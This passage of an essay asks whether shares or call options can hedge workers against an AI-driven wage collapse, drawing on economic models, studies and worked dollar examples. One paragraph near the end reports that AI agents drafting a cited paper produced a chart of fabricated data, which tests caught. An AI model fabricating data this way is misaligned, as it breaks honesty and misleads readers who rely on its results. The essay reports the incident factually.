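Economists disagree about whether wages and shares tend to move in the same direction or in opposite directions, and they have studied the question mainly with American data from years without a wage collapse.

Benzoni, Collin-Dufresne and Goldstein (2007), in *Portfolio Choice over the Life-Cycle*, argue that it is positive, but slow. In their model, wages and dividends can drift apart for a while, but the gap between them tends to return to its usual size:

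expected gap after t years = gap today × e^(−κt)

Here the gap is the difference between the logarithms of wages and dividends, minus its long-run average, and κ is the speed at which it closes. Economists call series tied together in this way cointegrated. In the main version of the model κ is 0.15, so half of any gap closes in about four and a half years, through changes in wages rather than dividends. If dividends jumped by 50%, expected wages would be about 24% higher after five years, and 37% higher after ten, than without the jump.

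A young worker in this model has a large stake in the stock market through her future pay. Benzoni and colleagues calculate that about half of a 20-year-old's human capital behaves like an investment in shares, and that returns on human capital and shares have a correlation of about 50%. The proportion stays near half for the first half of a career, then falls towards zero because an older worker will retire before her pay has caught up with profits. If half of the 35-year-old's $1.63 million of human capital behaved like shares, that would be about $800,000, or eight times her savings. Benzoni and colleagues conclude that the young should own no shares, and would bet against them if they could. In their main case, share ownership should peak six or seven years before retirement.

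The evidence for the link is weak. It appears in data from 1929 to 2004, but the data since the Second World War does not rule out that wages and dividends drift independently. This may be because such a slow process is hard to detect. If κ, the rate at which wages and dividends return to their long-run relationship, were 0.05, the link would take about 20 years to have much effect, so 60 years of data would contain only about three independent observations. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Lifecycle Investment Decisions and Labor Income Risk*, the main conclusions hold even if the link is almost undetectable. However, they depend on how much people dislike risk. For an investor somewhat more willing to take risks, the best strategy in the model is to put a lot of money into shares at a young age.

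Benzoni and colleagues also argue on economic grounds that wages and profits do not follow separate trends. If they did, the labour share would eventually approach zero or 100%, which they consider implausible. Their assumption is reasonable for planning an ordinary retirement, but it rules out a labour share heading towards zero, which is what a worker who wants this hedge is worried about.

### Good news for shareholders, bad news for workers?

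Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2008), in *The Returns on Human Capital*, reach the opposite conclusion. Nobody can observe the market value of people's future pay, so they infer it from how much people spend. In the simplest version of their method, households change their spending in line with unexpected changes in their total wealth:

surprise in spending = 0.21 × surprise in share returns + 0.79 × surprise in the return on human capital

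The weights are the estimated proportions of total wealth held in shares and in human capital. In American data from 1947 to 2004, a typical yearly surprise in share returns was about 15.6%. On its own, a rise of that size should increase spending by about 3.2%. But the typical surprise in spending was just 0.8%, and it was only loosely related to the stock market. If spending doesn't change when shares rise by 15.6%, the formula implies that the value of human capital has fallen by about 4.1%.

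The full calculation also allows for changes in expected future returns. It produced a correlation of −0.68 between returns on human capital and returns on shares in a 2006 draft of *The Returns on Human Capital*. Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh argue that a positive correlation like the one in Benzoni and colleagues' model would make people's spending react to the stock market much more than it does.

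The correlation of −0.68 does not by itself show that shares would hedge a worker against falling wages, because human capital can lose value without anyone's pay falling, as the 35-year-old's does when the interest rate rises. Much of the negative correlation comes from changes in the rate at which people discount future pay. Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh don't observe those changes, but attribute to them whatever movement in spending they can't otherwise explain.

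The observable part of human capital, news about pay, shows the opposite pattern. When shares did unexpectedly well, the outlook for wages usually improved too. One result is encouraging for the hedge, since good news about companies' future payouts to investors tended to coincide with bad news about future pay. In the yearly data, however, that relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. Earlier research also found a strong negative correlation between wages and profit rates across developed countries.

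The method also assumes a single household that owns all the shares and could sell its future pay. Real workers can't sell theirs, and many own few shares. That could be another reason total spending reacts so little to the stock market. Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh considered some differences between households, such as the rich being more willing to postpone spending, and concluded that these would make the puzzle worse.

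Past correlations between wages and share prices can't establish what would happen to shares in a wage collapse, because that depends on why wages fall. In a recession, companies sell less, so profits and wages fall together. If a machine takes over a job at a quarter of the cost, the employer's profit rises because the wage bill falls. The historical data include many recessions but no general replacement of workers, so they would probably show wages and share prices falling together even if shares were an excellent hedge against AI.

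### Profits at companies nobody can buy yet

Even if profits soar, they may not go to today's shareholders. In 2012, the economists Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas modelled an economy in which new inventions take business from existing firms. *Hedging the Singularity* explains that much of the gain goes to innovators who have not yet entered the economy. Investors therefore face what economists call displacement risk, because they can buy every share on the market today and still own no part of a company that later puts those firms out of business.

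In the simple economy, owners' income rises from $40 to $170. If companies that don't yet exist take half of the $170, today's companies still earn $85, more than twice what they earned before. Today's shareholders lose only if newcomers take more than about 76%:

$170 × (1 − newcomers' share) = $40

That wide margin overstates the protection. If today's companies issue more shares to pay for the new machines, each existing share becomes a claim on a smaller part of the profits. The margin is also much narrower in a milder case. If owners' income rose only from $40 to $60 while wages fell, newcomers would need to take just a third of the $60 to leave today's shareholders no better off.

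AI has already produced a version of this problem. Anthropic became one of the leading AI companies while founders, employees and private investors owned it. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Ordinary workers could not buy its shares directly during that year. They could own a stake indirectly through shares in Amazon or Google, which had invested in Anthropic, but those investments are small parts of very large companies. The same is true of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

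Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. A listing would let workers buy shares, but at a price that already reflected the growth investors expected. The shares would also give them almost no say in the company. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a trust elects most of the board, and that a single share held through the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. A worker relying on the shares after a wage collapse would depend on other people to decide when the company paid out its profits. Owning shares in one company also wouldn't protect her if a start-up overtook it.

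Some of the gains could go abroad. A worker in a country without important AI companies who holds only domestic shares could lose her pay to foreign software and see her shares fall as well. A fund that holds shares from many countries would partly protect her, since it would own the foreign companies that gain, provided they are publicly listed.

The gains could also go to customers. If several companies offer equally good AI, competition can push prices down until none of them makes much profit. Capital Economics, a research firm, points out that when AI removes the need for insurance brokers or travel agents, customers save the money they would have paid them. Lower prices would offset part of a worker's lost pay. If her pay halved and prices fell by 30%, her pay would buy about 29% less than before instead of 50% less, but her shares would not make up the remaining loss.

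Many listed companies could lose out because part of their profit depends on customers finding it difficult to search, compare and switch. AI agents that shop around could remove much of that profit. Xupeng Chen roughly estimated its size in a March 2026 stress test of an AI-driven economic crisis, the first version of what became Meng and Chen's *How Much Labour Displacement* (2026). The estimate is 60 to 80% of the profit margin for business software priced per user, a US market of about $300 billion a year, and 50 to 70% for management consulting. An investor in a broad fund owns these companies along with the ones that gain.

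### What share prices show about AI

Recent share prices give some idea of which companies investors expect to gain from AI. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used records from OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. The records cover 380 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that these models read and write) and about 2% of current worldwide use. They combined tokens, spending and the number of users into a weekly measure of growth in AI use.

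They then measured how closely each listed American company's share price had followed this growth over the previous 13 weeks, after adjusting for overall market movements. They sorted the companies by this measure into five groups of about 680, recorded the next week's returns, and repeated this for 108 weeks from March 2024 to March 2026. With companies weighted by size, the most exposed group beat the least exposed by an average of 0.604 percentage points a week. A steady gap of this size would compound to about 90% over the period, before trading costs.

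A boom in technology shares does not fully explain the gap, which was still between 0.35 and 0.53 points a week after controlling for the returns of chip makers, the high-tech industry or funds that specialise in AI. Leaving out the weeks in which leading AI companies released new models reduced it to 0.343 points, so it did not depend only on those releases. In the five days around the releases, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7%.

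A worker would have found it hard to earn this return. The groups changed every week, and much of the gap came from poor returns in the least exposed group, so she would have had to bet against those shares to profit from it. The most exposed group earned 0.441% a week more than safe assets, but its returns varied so much that this could have been luck. When every company was weighted equally, the gap between the top and bottom groups shrank to 0.293 percentage points and was only marginally significant.

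The exposed companies also include some that don't make AI. Across industries, exposure was most positive in retail and most negative in health care and non-durable goods. Outside the United States, the weekly gap was about 0.10 points in developed countries. In emerging markets, including China, it was 0.05 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A worker in one of those markets would have had more trouble finding local shares that reliably gained from AI.

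These returns come from two years in which AI use grew quickly and most people's pay did not fall, so they don't establish that exposed shares would rise in a wage collapse. Borri and colleagues acknowledge that investors may simply have been revising their views about which companies AI would help. If investors have finished revising those views, the gap could disappear even if AI keeps improving.

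An earlier study by Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang is closer to the worker's problem. For each company, they estimated how many of its employees' tasks AI could perform. According to Borri and colleagues' summary, shares in companies with highly exposed staff rose by about 5% relative to the others after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Investors may have expected AI to save those companies money on wages, or they may have expected the staff to become more productive and keep their jobs, in which case the shares would rise without any loss for the workers.

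Borri and colleagues also matched companies to the occupations they employ. Work that involves persuading, teaching and dealing with people was associated with higher exposure, meaning that the employers' shares did better when AI use grew. Analytical work was associated with lower exposure. Existing estimates of how easily AI could automate each occupation explained less than 2% of the variation in exposure scores, so a worker who uses a published list of "AI-exposed" jobs to pick shares may buy the wrong ones.

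The results suggest caution about holding shares in one's own employer, a common investment. An analyst whose employer loses business to AI could lose her job and see those shares fall in the same month. A fund that leaves out her industry would be a better hedge.

### When wages and shares fall together

A wage collapse could bring down the stock market. *A financial-history thought experiment from the future* (2026) reproduces a scenario from Citrini Research, written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI has worked extremely well, but unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its 2026 peak. If the 35-year-old had put her $100,000 into the index at the peak, she would have $62,000 when she was most likely to need it. The scenario was widely read in February 2026 and may have contributed to a fall in software shares that month.

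Chen's stress test describes a possible crisis in which AI replaces workers and income moves to the owners of capital, who spend less of each extra dollar. Companies then sell less, and to protect their profits they replace more workers, which reduces spending again. If the government does nothing, consumer spending ends up 5 to 12% lower over ten years in the "rapid" case and 15 to 30% lower in the "extreme" case. American consumer spending fell by 5% in the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

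The result depends heavily on how much owners spend. Chen assumes that workers spend 85 cents of each extra dollar and owners 15 cents, because the two figures must add up to a dollar in his formula. He notes that estimates for owners are 30 to 40 cents. The table applies both assumptions to the simple economy, in which wages fall from $60 to $30 and owners' income rises from $40 to $170.

| Owners spend | Total spending before AI | Total spending after AI | Change |
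|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cents of each dollar | $57 | $51 | −11% |
| 35 cents of each dollar | $65 | $85 | +31% |

With the more realistic figure, spending rises by nearly a third and demand does not collapse. The table also counts only consumer spending, but owners would create demand too if they used the rest of their profits to build data centres and power stations. Capital Economics thinks there is a real but specific danger that demand would fall if a few technology companies made enormous profits and tried to save them.

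A collapse in demand therefore seems most likely if wages fall before output has grown much. If AI cut wages from $60 to $30 and output stayed at $100, owners would receive $70. Even if they spent 35 cents of each dollar, total spending would fall from $65 to $50. The fall in wages would then also hurt most of the companies that sell to workers.

Debt could make this worse. By Chen's formula, a borrower with a good credit record and an income 1.5 times her loan payments has a 2.1% chance of defaulting in a year. That chance rises to 18.1% if her income falls permanently by 20%, and to 40.3% if it falls by 30%. Applying the same formula to a 50% fall gives about 92%. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their mortgages, so a general wage collapse could ruin even lenders that had made sensible loans. Private credit funds, which are non-bank lenders to companies, manage $2.5 trillion worldwide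 and have lent heavily to software companies that AI could undercut.

Those default rates come from a formula with assumed inputs, not records of real borrowers. Chen explains that income losses could cause a national mortgage crisis only if they lasted, hit many borrowers at once, and left them unable to renegotiate or refinance their loans. The first two conditions describe a wage collapse fairly well, while the third depends on interest rates, house prices and the government. When Detroit's car industry collapsed in the 2000s, house prices there fell by 40%, but such a regional disaster need not bring down the national banking system. Falling prices would make food or clothes cheaper for a worker on lower pay but would not reduce her mortgage payment.

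Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with different inputs. In the median run, new kinds of work absorbed the people whom AI displaced. In about 14% of runs, demand fell short by more than 30%. The 14% figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so it is not a forecast. In the rapid case, the labour share fell towards zero without a government response, but stayed above 40% when the government made large payments to households within six months.

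By December 2026, Meng and Chen had turned to the narrower question of whether studies that find no job losses from AI rule out large ones. They conclude that the main American employment data do not, because all the working time people save with AI could still be turning into lower employment. The first step of the spiral therefore remains possible, but this finding doesn't support the later steps.

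Shares could recover after such a crash if machines eventually produced much more than people used to. But someone without a salary may have to sell while prices are low to pay her rent. Shares that fell by 38% in the year she was laid off and rose fivefold over the next fifteen years would protect her only if she could wait to sell them.

### When AI shares fall and wages don't recover

AI shares can also fall for reasons that don't help workers. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The wider Nasdaq index fell 5.5% on November 5, to 24,315. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) put that level at about 12% below the index's October record. The Nasdaq fell again on December 4, to 24,187, as Xinhua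 reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

If the 35-year-old had moved her savings into chip shares at the end of September, she would have lost about $25,000 in two months. Pay was not keeping up with prices, so the labour market did not offset the loss. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors were worried about the financing of AI, the returns on AI spending, and whether the US midterm results would slow data-centre construction. None of these worries implies higher pay for accountants or paralegals.

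A fall in AI shares would be less of a problem if it meant that jobs were safer. The worker would lose some savings, but her human capital, which is worth far more, would be more secure. A hedge should work this way, and AI shares may partly do so if AI turns out to be less capable than investors hoped. But share prices also depend on interest rates, especially when profits are far away. A company that will pay out $100 in 20 years is worth $37.69 today at an interest rate of 5%, and $25.84 at 7%. The rise in rates cuts the price by 31% even though the company and its technology haven't changed.

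Economists at the New York Fed warned in May 2026 that spending on AI could push up the prices of memory chips and energy before the technology makes the economy more productive (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). The resulting inflation could bring down share prices that depend on those later productivity gains, while companies would still owe the money they had borrowed to invest. AI shares would then fall when rising prices had already reduced what wages could buy.

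If companies stopped building data centres, many of the workers who build them would also lose their jobs. Borri and colleagues cite research showing that shares in companies that invest more in AI react more strongly to movements in the whole market. A worker who replaces a broad fund with AI shares should therefore expect larger losses in an ordinary crash, in return for a larger gain if AI replaces workers and these companies keep the profits.

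The table shows four possible futures. Her pay falls sharply in the first three, but she can rely on shares to compensate her only in the first.

| Future | Wages | Broad shares | AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers, and listed companies keep much of the profit | Fall sharply | Rise | Probably rise most |
| AI replaces workers, but private companies, new firms or customers get most of the gain | Fall sharply | Little change, or fall | Uncertain; today's leaders may lose |
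| Wages fall before output grows, and demand and credit collapse | Fall sharply | Fall | Probably fall, though some may recover later |
| Investors lose confidence in AI, or interest rates rise | Little change, or fall slightly | Fall | Fall most |

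## How large a position would a worker need?

Suppose AI replaces workers and listed companies keep much of the profit, so that shares do rise when wages fall. The 35-year-old still has to own enough of them to make up for her lost pay. The size of the holding follows from

position × gain per dollar invested = lost pay

If an index fund doubles, each dollar in it gains a dollar, so she needs $800,000 in the fund, eight times her savings, to replace $800,000 of pay. If the fund triples, she needs $400,000. An investment that rises tenfold gains $9 on each dollar, so about $89,000 would be enough, but few investments rise tenfold and nobody can reliably pick them in advance.

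These figures are probably too low, because she was already counting on some growth in her savings to pay for her retirement. If the fund would have risen by 50% without a collapse and doubles with one, only the extra 50 cents per dollar invested makes up for lost pay, so she would need $1.6 million.

Her position improves if the collapse comes later. Suppose she adds $10,000 a year to her savings and earns 3% after inflation. In 15 years, at age 50, she would have about $342,000, and halving her pay for her remaining 17 working years would cost her about $527,000. To cover that loss, each dollar of savings would have to gain about $1.54, compared with $8 today. But if the collapse came in the next five years, she would have little more saved than she has now.

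### Borrowing to hold more shares

A worker can borrow to buy more shares than she could afford with her own money. Advocates of lifecycle investing recommend this for young people whether or not AI threatens their wages. Most people own few shares at 30 and many at 60, so their retirement depends heavily on how the market does in the last few years of their careers. Borrowing to buy shares when young and holding fewer when old spreads the risk over more years.

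The argument treats future pay as part of a person's wealth. In 1969, the economist Robert Merton derived a rule for how much of it to put into shares:

proportion in shares = (expected return on shares − safe interest rate) ÷ (dislike of risk × variance of share returns)

Suppose shares are expected to return 5 percentage points a year more than safe assets, with a standard deviation of 20% (a variance of 0.04). For someone whose dislike of risk is 2.5 on the scale economists use, the rule gives an allocation of 50% to shares. For the 35-year-old, that is $50,000 if the rule is applied to her savings alone. Lifecycle investing applies it to her savings plus her $1.63 million of human capital, which gives $865,000 in shares.

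How much of the $865,000 she has to buy depends on how her future pay behaves.

| How her future pay behaves | Shares she should own | Compared with her savings |
|---|---|---|
| Like a safe bond | $865,000 | 8.7 times |
| Half of it like shares, as in Benzoni and colleagues' model | $50,000 | Half |
| Falls in value by $800,000 when shares double | $1,665,000 | 17 times |

In the second row, her job already gives her about $815,000 of exposure to the stock market, so she needs only a little more. In the third row, her job works like an $800,000 bet against the market, so her first $800,000 of stock would only cancel that out. Automation risk moves a worker towards the third row, but it may not be the main influence on her pay in most years. A holding that suits a wage collapse could therefore be far too large for an ordinary recession.

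The share of wealth the rule puts into shares also depends on their expected return. Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (2026) says AI now puts both people's jobs and their savings at risk, though these risks may partly offset each other, and suggests that investors might demand a higher return for holding shares. If the extra return rose from 5 to 6 percentage points, the rule would put 60% of her total wealth into shares, or another $173,000.

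People who follow this approach rarely borrow more than they have saved. If the 35-year-old borrowed $100,000 and held $200,000 of shares, the shares would be only 12% of her total wealth. To hold $800,000 of shares, she would have to borrow $700,000. At 5% interest, the loan would cost $35,000 a year, or 44% of her salary before tax. A 12.5% fall in the market, about as much as the Nasdaq lost in the autumn of 2026, would wipe out her savings, and the lender would probably sell her shares before then. American rules generally stop ordinary investors from borrowing more than half the price of the shares they buy, so she could not easily get such a loan.

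A smaller loan can also force her to sell during a crash. In the Rational Reminder podcast episode *When Stock Crashes Matter for Long-Term Investors*, Patrick Adams describes evidence from American tax records that high-income households sell shares during crashes. Many are wealthy but have little cash compared with their income, which tends to fall when the market does. A worker with a loan to repay would be under more pressure to sell than these households.

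### Buying options instead

In 2026, the AI researcher Thomas Kwa proposed hedging with call options, which require much less money than shares. He assumed that automation could cost a worker about ten years' salary, and that the S&P 500 would probably at least double if it happened. By his estimate, someone with two years' salary saved would need about four times her savings in shares to be equally well off whether automation took five years or twenty.

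A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, until a certain date. If the market price is higher on that date, she can buy at the strike price and sell at once for a profit. If it is lower, the option expires worthless and she loses what she paid. For each dollar spent,

payout = (share price at expiry − strike price) ÷ price of the option

or nothing if the share price is below the strike price.

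Kwa's example used SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, which cost $683 a share at the time. An option to buy it at $1,000 until June 2028, about two and a half years away, cost $4.47. If the fund doubled to $1,366, the option would pay $366, about 82 times its price. Options like this come in contracts for 100 shares, so to receive about $800,000, the 35-year-old would buy 22 contracts at $447 each, for $9,834. The table compares these contracts with the same amount in the fund, ignoring tax and dividends.

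| Change in the fund by expiry | The 22 contracts pay | $9,834 in the fund becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 38% | Nothing | $6,100 |
| Rises by 40% | Nothing | $13,800 |
| Rises by 50% | $53,900 | $14,800 |
| Rises by 60% | $204,000 | $15,700 |
| Rises by 75% | $430,000 | $17,200 |
| Doubles | $805,000 | $19,700 |

She can lose at most $9,834, and no lender can force her to sell. But she gets a payout only if share prices rise very sharply in a short time. Even if they rose 40% in two and a half years, she would get nothing. She would also get nothing if the economy were automated but share prices rose by only 10% a year, which would leave them 27% higher at expiry. Kwa acknowledged that the hedge could fail if automation brought growth of only about 10% a year.

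Kwa first suggested that someone with two years' salary saved might put 10% of their wealth into these options purely as a hedge. He later restated this as about 0.2 years' salary, perhaps less, because the potential loss doesn't grow with a person's savings. For the 35-year-old, 0.2 years' salary is $16,000, which would cover her $800,000 loss if the fund rose by about 80%. Another participant in the discussion calculated that, in the median outcome, a person with 10% of their wealth in the options would end up about 12.7% poorer than someone who held only the fund. Kwa replied that he had chosen a distant strike price deliberately, since a 10% rise in the market probably wouldn't mean losing his future salary.

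The worker would also have to buy new cover every few years. At the same price, the 35-year-old would spend $9,834 about 13 times before she turned 67. That comes to $128,000 in total, or about $3,900 a year, nearly 5% of her salary. Each new option would have a strike price well above the market price at the time, so the fund could rise by 40% in each of two successive periods, almost doubling in five years, without either set of options paying anything. Similarly, one-year policies against a 20% fall in wages could pay nothing if wages fell gradually.

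Options on the S&P 500 index itself run for five or six years, and Kwa thought them much better for anyone who expected automation in that time. But they often cost more than $30,000 each, nearly a third of the 35-year-old's savings, and the gap between their buying and selling prices can be wide. Kwa had 30% of his own wealth in the shorter options and another 30% in semiconductor shares. He said this was partly speculation, and it is far more than a hedge requires by his own calculations.

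### Would the option pay when the job goes?

Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn over many years. One participant therefore objected that a two-year option is a bet on when investors will change their minds about AI, and that this could happen long before or long after AI can do the worker's job.

The option works reasonably well if investors change their minds early. If the market doubles in 2027 and the 35-year-old loses her job in 2032, she would have $805,000, provided she hadn't spent it or lost it on other investments. But if she loses her job in 2027 and the market doesn't rise until 2029, the June 2028 options expire worthless just when she can least afford new ones. Waiting until investors are convinced may also be too late, because a new option bought after the market has doubled pays only if the market rises a great deal further.

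Higher interest rates could also hold share prices down even as AI raised profits. One suggestion in the discussion was to guard against this by adding put options on a fund of long-term US government bonds. These options gain value when the fund's price falls, and by one estimate in the discussion, it would fall about 65% if interest rates rose from 4.9% to 15%. The options would cover one more way the hedge could fail, but the worker would have to pay another premium every few years.

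Other participants asked why an amateur should expect to beat professional investors, who have surely thought about AI. One had asked traders at recruitment events and found that they took advanced AI seriously. The reply was that a hedge can be worth buying even if the option is fairly priced. A homeowner can sensibly buy fire insurance even if the insurer knows the risk better than she does, because she needs the money most after a fire. Similarly, if two portfolios have the same range of possible returns, a worker should prefer the one that does well when she loses her job.

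A wage collapse is an aggregate risk, so if millions of workers wanted the same options at once, sellers could charge well above the expected payout. This differs from an ordinary layoff, where the market puts no price on the risk to one person's job because people can diversify it away.

The remaining objection was that the profits might go to companies outside the index. Kwa had raised this possibility himself, and others added that the leading AI companies might never list their shares if they could raise enough money privately, though Anthropic has since filed to list its shares. A worker could add options on a fund of large Chinese companies in case the gains went to China, but their prices implied yearly swings of 32%, compared with 15.4% for the SPY option. Higher expected swings make an option more expensive, so the Chinese half of the position would cost considerably more.

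### What households do

In *Artificial Intelligence, Human Capital Risk and Household Portfolio Choice*, a University of Cambridge working paper, Berg, Danyu-Zhang and colleagues (2026) study how AI affects household investment. Earlier researchers asked more generally whether people adjust their investments to the risks in their pay. Much of that work comes from Scandinavia, where official records show both pay and investments. Swedish banks, for example, have to report the market value of their customers' investments.

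*Hedging Labor Income Risk* (Betermier, Jansson and colleagues, 2011) followed 73,346 Swedish households from 1999 to 2002. In 3,815 of them, the main earner moved to a different industry, or started or stopped work, between 2000 and 2001. The study compared each household's investments before and after the change. This is better than comparing different households, because people who like risk may choose both risky jobs and risky investments.

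When the variability of their pay rose by 20%, households cut the proportion of their portfolio in risky assets, mainly shares, by about 20%. A household that moved from metal recycling, which had the steadiest pay, to fund management, which had the least steady, would cut that proportion by up to 35%, or $15,575 of risky assets.

People don't change jobs at random, so something else in their lives could have caused both the job change and the change in their investments. Betermier and colleagues tested this using changes in the riskiness of households' pay between 1996 and 1998. If cautious people simply tended to choose safe jobs and sell shares, those earlier changes should also have predicted what households did with their investments after 1999, but they didn't.

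Catherine, Sodini and Zhang (2022) studied the risk of a very large fall in income when the stock market is doing badly, which is closer to a wage collapse. Swedish workers who faced more of this risk were less likely to own shares, and those who owned shares held fewer. The pattern was stronger for people whose wealth consisted mostly of future pay, and disappeared as workers approached retirement. It also appeared between identical twins, so upbringing and genes are unlikely to explain it.

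The adjustment can be small. *Income Volatility and Portfolio Choices* (Chang, Hong and colleagues, 2020) used Norwegian records and found that households whose income risk doubled cut the share of their financial assets in risky investments by 5 percentage points. For the 35-year-old, that would mean moving $5,000.

All three studies found that people held fewer shares when their pay became riskier. That makes sense if pay and share prices fall together, as they do in a recession. But if AI makes shares rise when pay falls, a worker should buy more. If she sells because she is nervous about AI, she may be protecting herself against a recession instead of an AI-driven fall in pay.

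People also choose shares that add to the risk they already face from their income. In a 2006 study described by Betermier and colleagues, Massimo Massa and Andrei Simonov found that the individual shares Swedish households owned tended to be closely related to the household's own income, the opposite of a hedge. Massa and Simonov attributed this to familiarity, since people know more about companies in their own line of work. The tendency was considerably weaker among people who had changed profession, moved to another area or been unemployed.

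Staff at AI companies can have an extreme form of this problem. Gioino (2026) points out in *AI's entry-level hiring nightmare is another gift to boomers' retirement plans* that their salary, bonus, career and shares may all depend on one company.

Many other Americans already own a stake in AI without choosing to. Gioino reports that the ten largest mutual funds in workplace retirement plans hold an average of 38% of their assets in technology and communications companies. If the 35-year-old's $100,000 is in funds like these, she has about $38,000 in those industries. Those holdings would have to rise about 22-fold to cover her loss.

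Better financial advice might persuade more people to own shares. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, found that if people followed GPT-5.2's recommendations, more of them would own broad share funds, and they would hold a smaller proportion of their savings in shares as they aged, much as lifecycle theory suggests. They would also keep more money in reserve. But people with hardly any savings would gain little from advice on how to divide them.

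### Too little to start with

Share ownership is concentrated among people with few working years left to insure. Gioino reports that baby boomers, who make up about a fifth of the American population, own 54% of US shares and more than $85 trillion of assets. Gen Z is about as large and has $6 trillion of wealth of all kinds, an average of roughly $90,000 each. Most have less than that, because a few rich people raise the average. Even if all of Gen Z's wealth were in an index fund that doubled, the average gain would replace little more than two years' pay for someone earning $40,000.

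In older surveys of American households, about 30% of those aged 21 to 25 had any money in shares or other risky investments, compared with 65% of those aged 56 to 60. The younger investors also put a smaller proportion of their financial assets into these investments.

The next table applies the sizing rule to four workers who retire at 67. Their savings figures are illustrative. The table assumes that each worker loses half their pay from now until retirement, and it discounts that loss at a 3% interest rate. The last column uses the price of Kwa's option and assumes that the fund doubles before the option expires.

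| Worker | Savings | Lost pay | Gain needed on each dollar saved | Cost of options, as a share of savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25, earning $40,000 | $5,000 | $474,000 | $95 | 116% |
| Aged 35, earning $30,000 | $2,000 | $306,000 | $153 | 187% |
| Aged 35, earning $80,000 | $100,000 | About $800,000 | $8 | 10% |
| Aged 60, earning $80,000 | $700,000 | $249,000 | $0.36 | 0.4% |

The 60-year-old barely needs a hedge, because an ordinary index fund would only have to rise by 36%. For the two workers with the least savings, even the options would cost more than they own, and would probably expire worthless. The lower-paid 35-year-old has saved $2,000, which is less than a month's pay, and she will probably need it for a car repair or a short spell without work long before any collapse.

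The most AI-exposed jobs tend to be well-paid office jobs, so many of the people at risk have savings. But exposure alone is a poor guide to who would suffer most, according to Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, which counts savings among the things that help people through a job loss. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimate that 6.1 million American workers, 4.2% of the workforce they studied, are in highly exposed occupations whose workers have little capacity to adapt. Most of these jobs are clerical or administrative. A government or someone else would have to provide the capital for workers like these to hold a useful hedge.

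## What would the cover cost, judging by market prices?

The capital needed for a hedge, whoever provides it, depends on the market price of a dollar paid out if wages collapse. Many of the examples so far assumed a fair price, at which a dollar of cover against a 5% risk costs five cents. Real prices can be several times higher or lower, even when everyone agrees on the odds.

### Why the price differs from the odds

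An extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poor than when they are rich. For a claim that pays $1 if an event happens,

price = probability of the event × value of a dollar to the marginal investor if it happens

The marginal investor is the one who, at the current price, is only just willing to buy or sell one more claim. The value is relative to a dollar today, and economists often assume that it follows

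value of a dollar = (spending then ÷ spending now)^(−dislike of risk)

If someone's coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to them after their spending doubles, and four times as much after it halves.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a collapse next year, and the marginal investor's spending stays the same without one. Ignoring interest, the prices are as follows.

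| Marginal investor's spending in a collapse | Value of a dollar then | Price of $1 paid only in a collapse | Cost of $800,000 of cover | Price of $1 paid whatever happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | $0.25 | 1.25¢ | $10,000 | 96¢ |
| Stays the same | $1 | 5¢ | $40,000 | 100¢ |
| Halves | $4 | 20¢ | $160,000 | 115¢ |

The 35-year-old could pay $10,000 or $160,000 for the same cover, depending on who sells it. Kalshi's traders charged 52 cents for cover against 9% unemployment, and part of that price may be due to buyers who expect to be poorer.

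In the simple economy described earlier, a collapse cuts workers' income from $60 to $30 and raises owners' income from $40 to $170. At first, workers would pay up to 20 cents for each dollar of cover, and owners would sell it for anything above 0.3 cents. With no limit on trading, they would continue until an extra dollar of cover was worth the same to both groups. Because a collapse doubles total income, they would reach that point when it would also double each group's spending, at a price of 1.25 cents. Workers would then give up about $1.15 of their $60 without a collapse, and receive about $88 on top of their $30 if one came.

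Cover on those terms would be a bargain, but the example assumes that both groups dislike risk equally and that the owners can make a binding promise to pay the $88. If the people who gain most from AI don't sell cover, workers have to buy it from people who also expect to lose from AI, and the price rises above the expected payout.

### A model in which AI shares cost double

*Hedging the Singularity* applies this reasoning to shares. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board (not the Chen who wrote the stress test described earlier), released the current version in July 2026. AI agents wrote most of it. Chen supplied an outline and a set of tests, and agents running on the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 revised the paper until it passed nearly all of them. The tests caught a chart of fabricated data in an early draft. Chen chose the best of five drafts to develop and corrected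 a few errors by hand.

In the model, a typical household sets the price of public shares. A second group, the "AI owners", holds founders' stakes and other private shares that the household can't buy. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it. The household's consumption then falls by 25%, since 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Its coefficient of relative risk aversion is 4, so an extra dollar is worth 0.75^(−4), or about 3.16, times as much to it after a singularity as before.

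AI shares pay 15% of all dividends at the start and 32% after the first singularity. Total dividends also grow by 50%, so dividends on AI shares rise to 3.2 times their old level and dividends on other shares rise to 1.2 times theirs. Both kinds of share pay more when the household is poorer, but the increase is much larger for AI shares.

The price of a share, as a multiple of its yearly dividend, is

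price ÷ dividend = A ÷ (1 − A)

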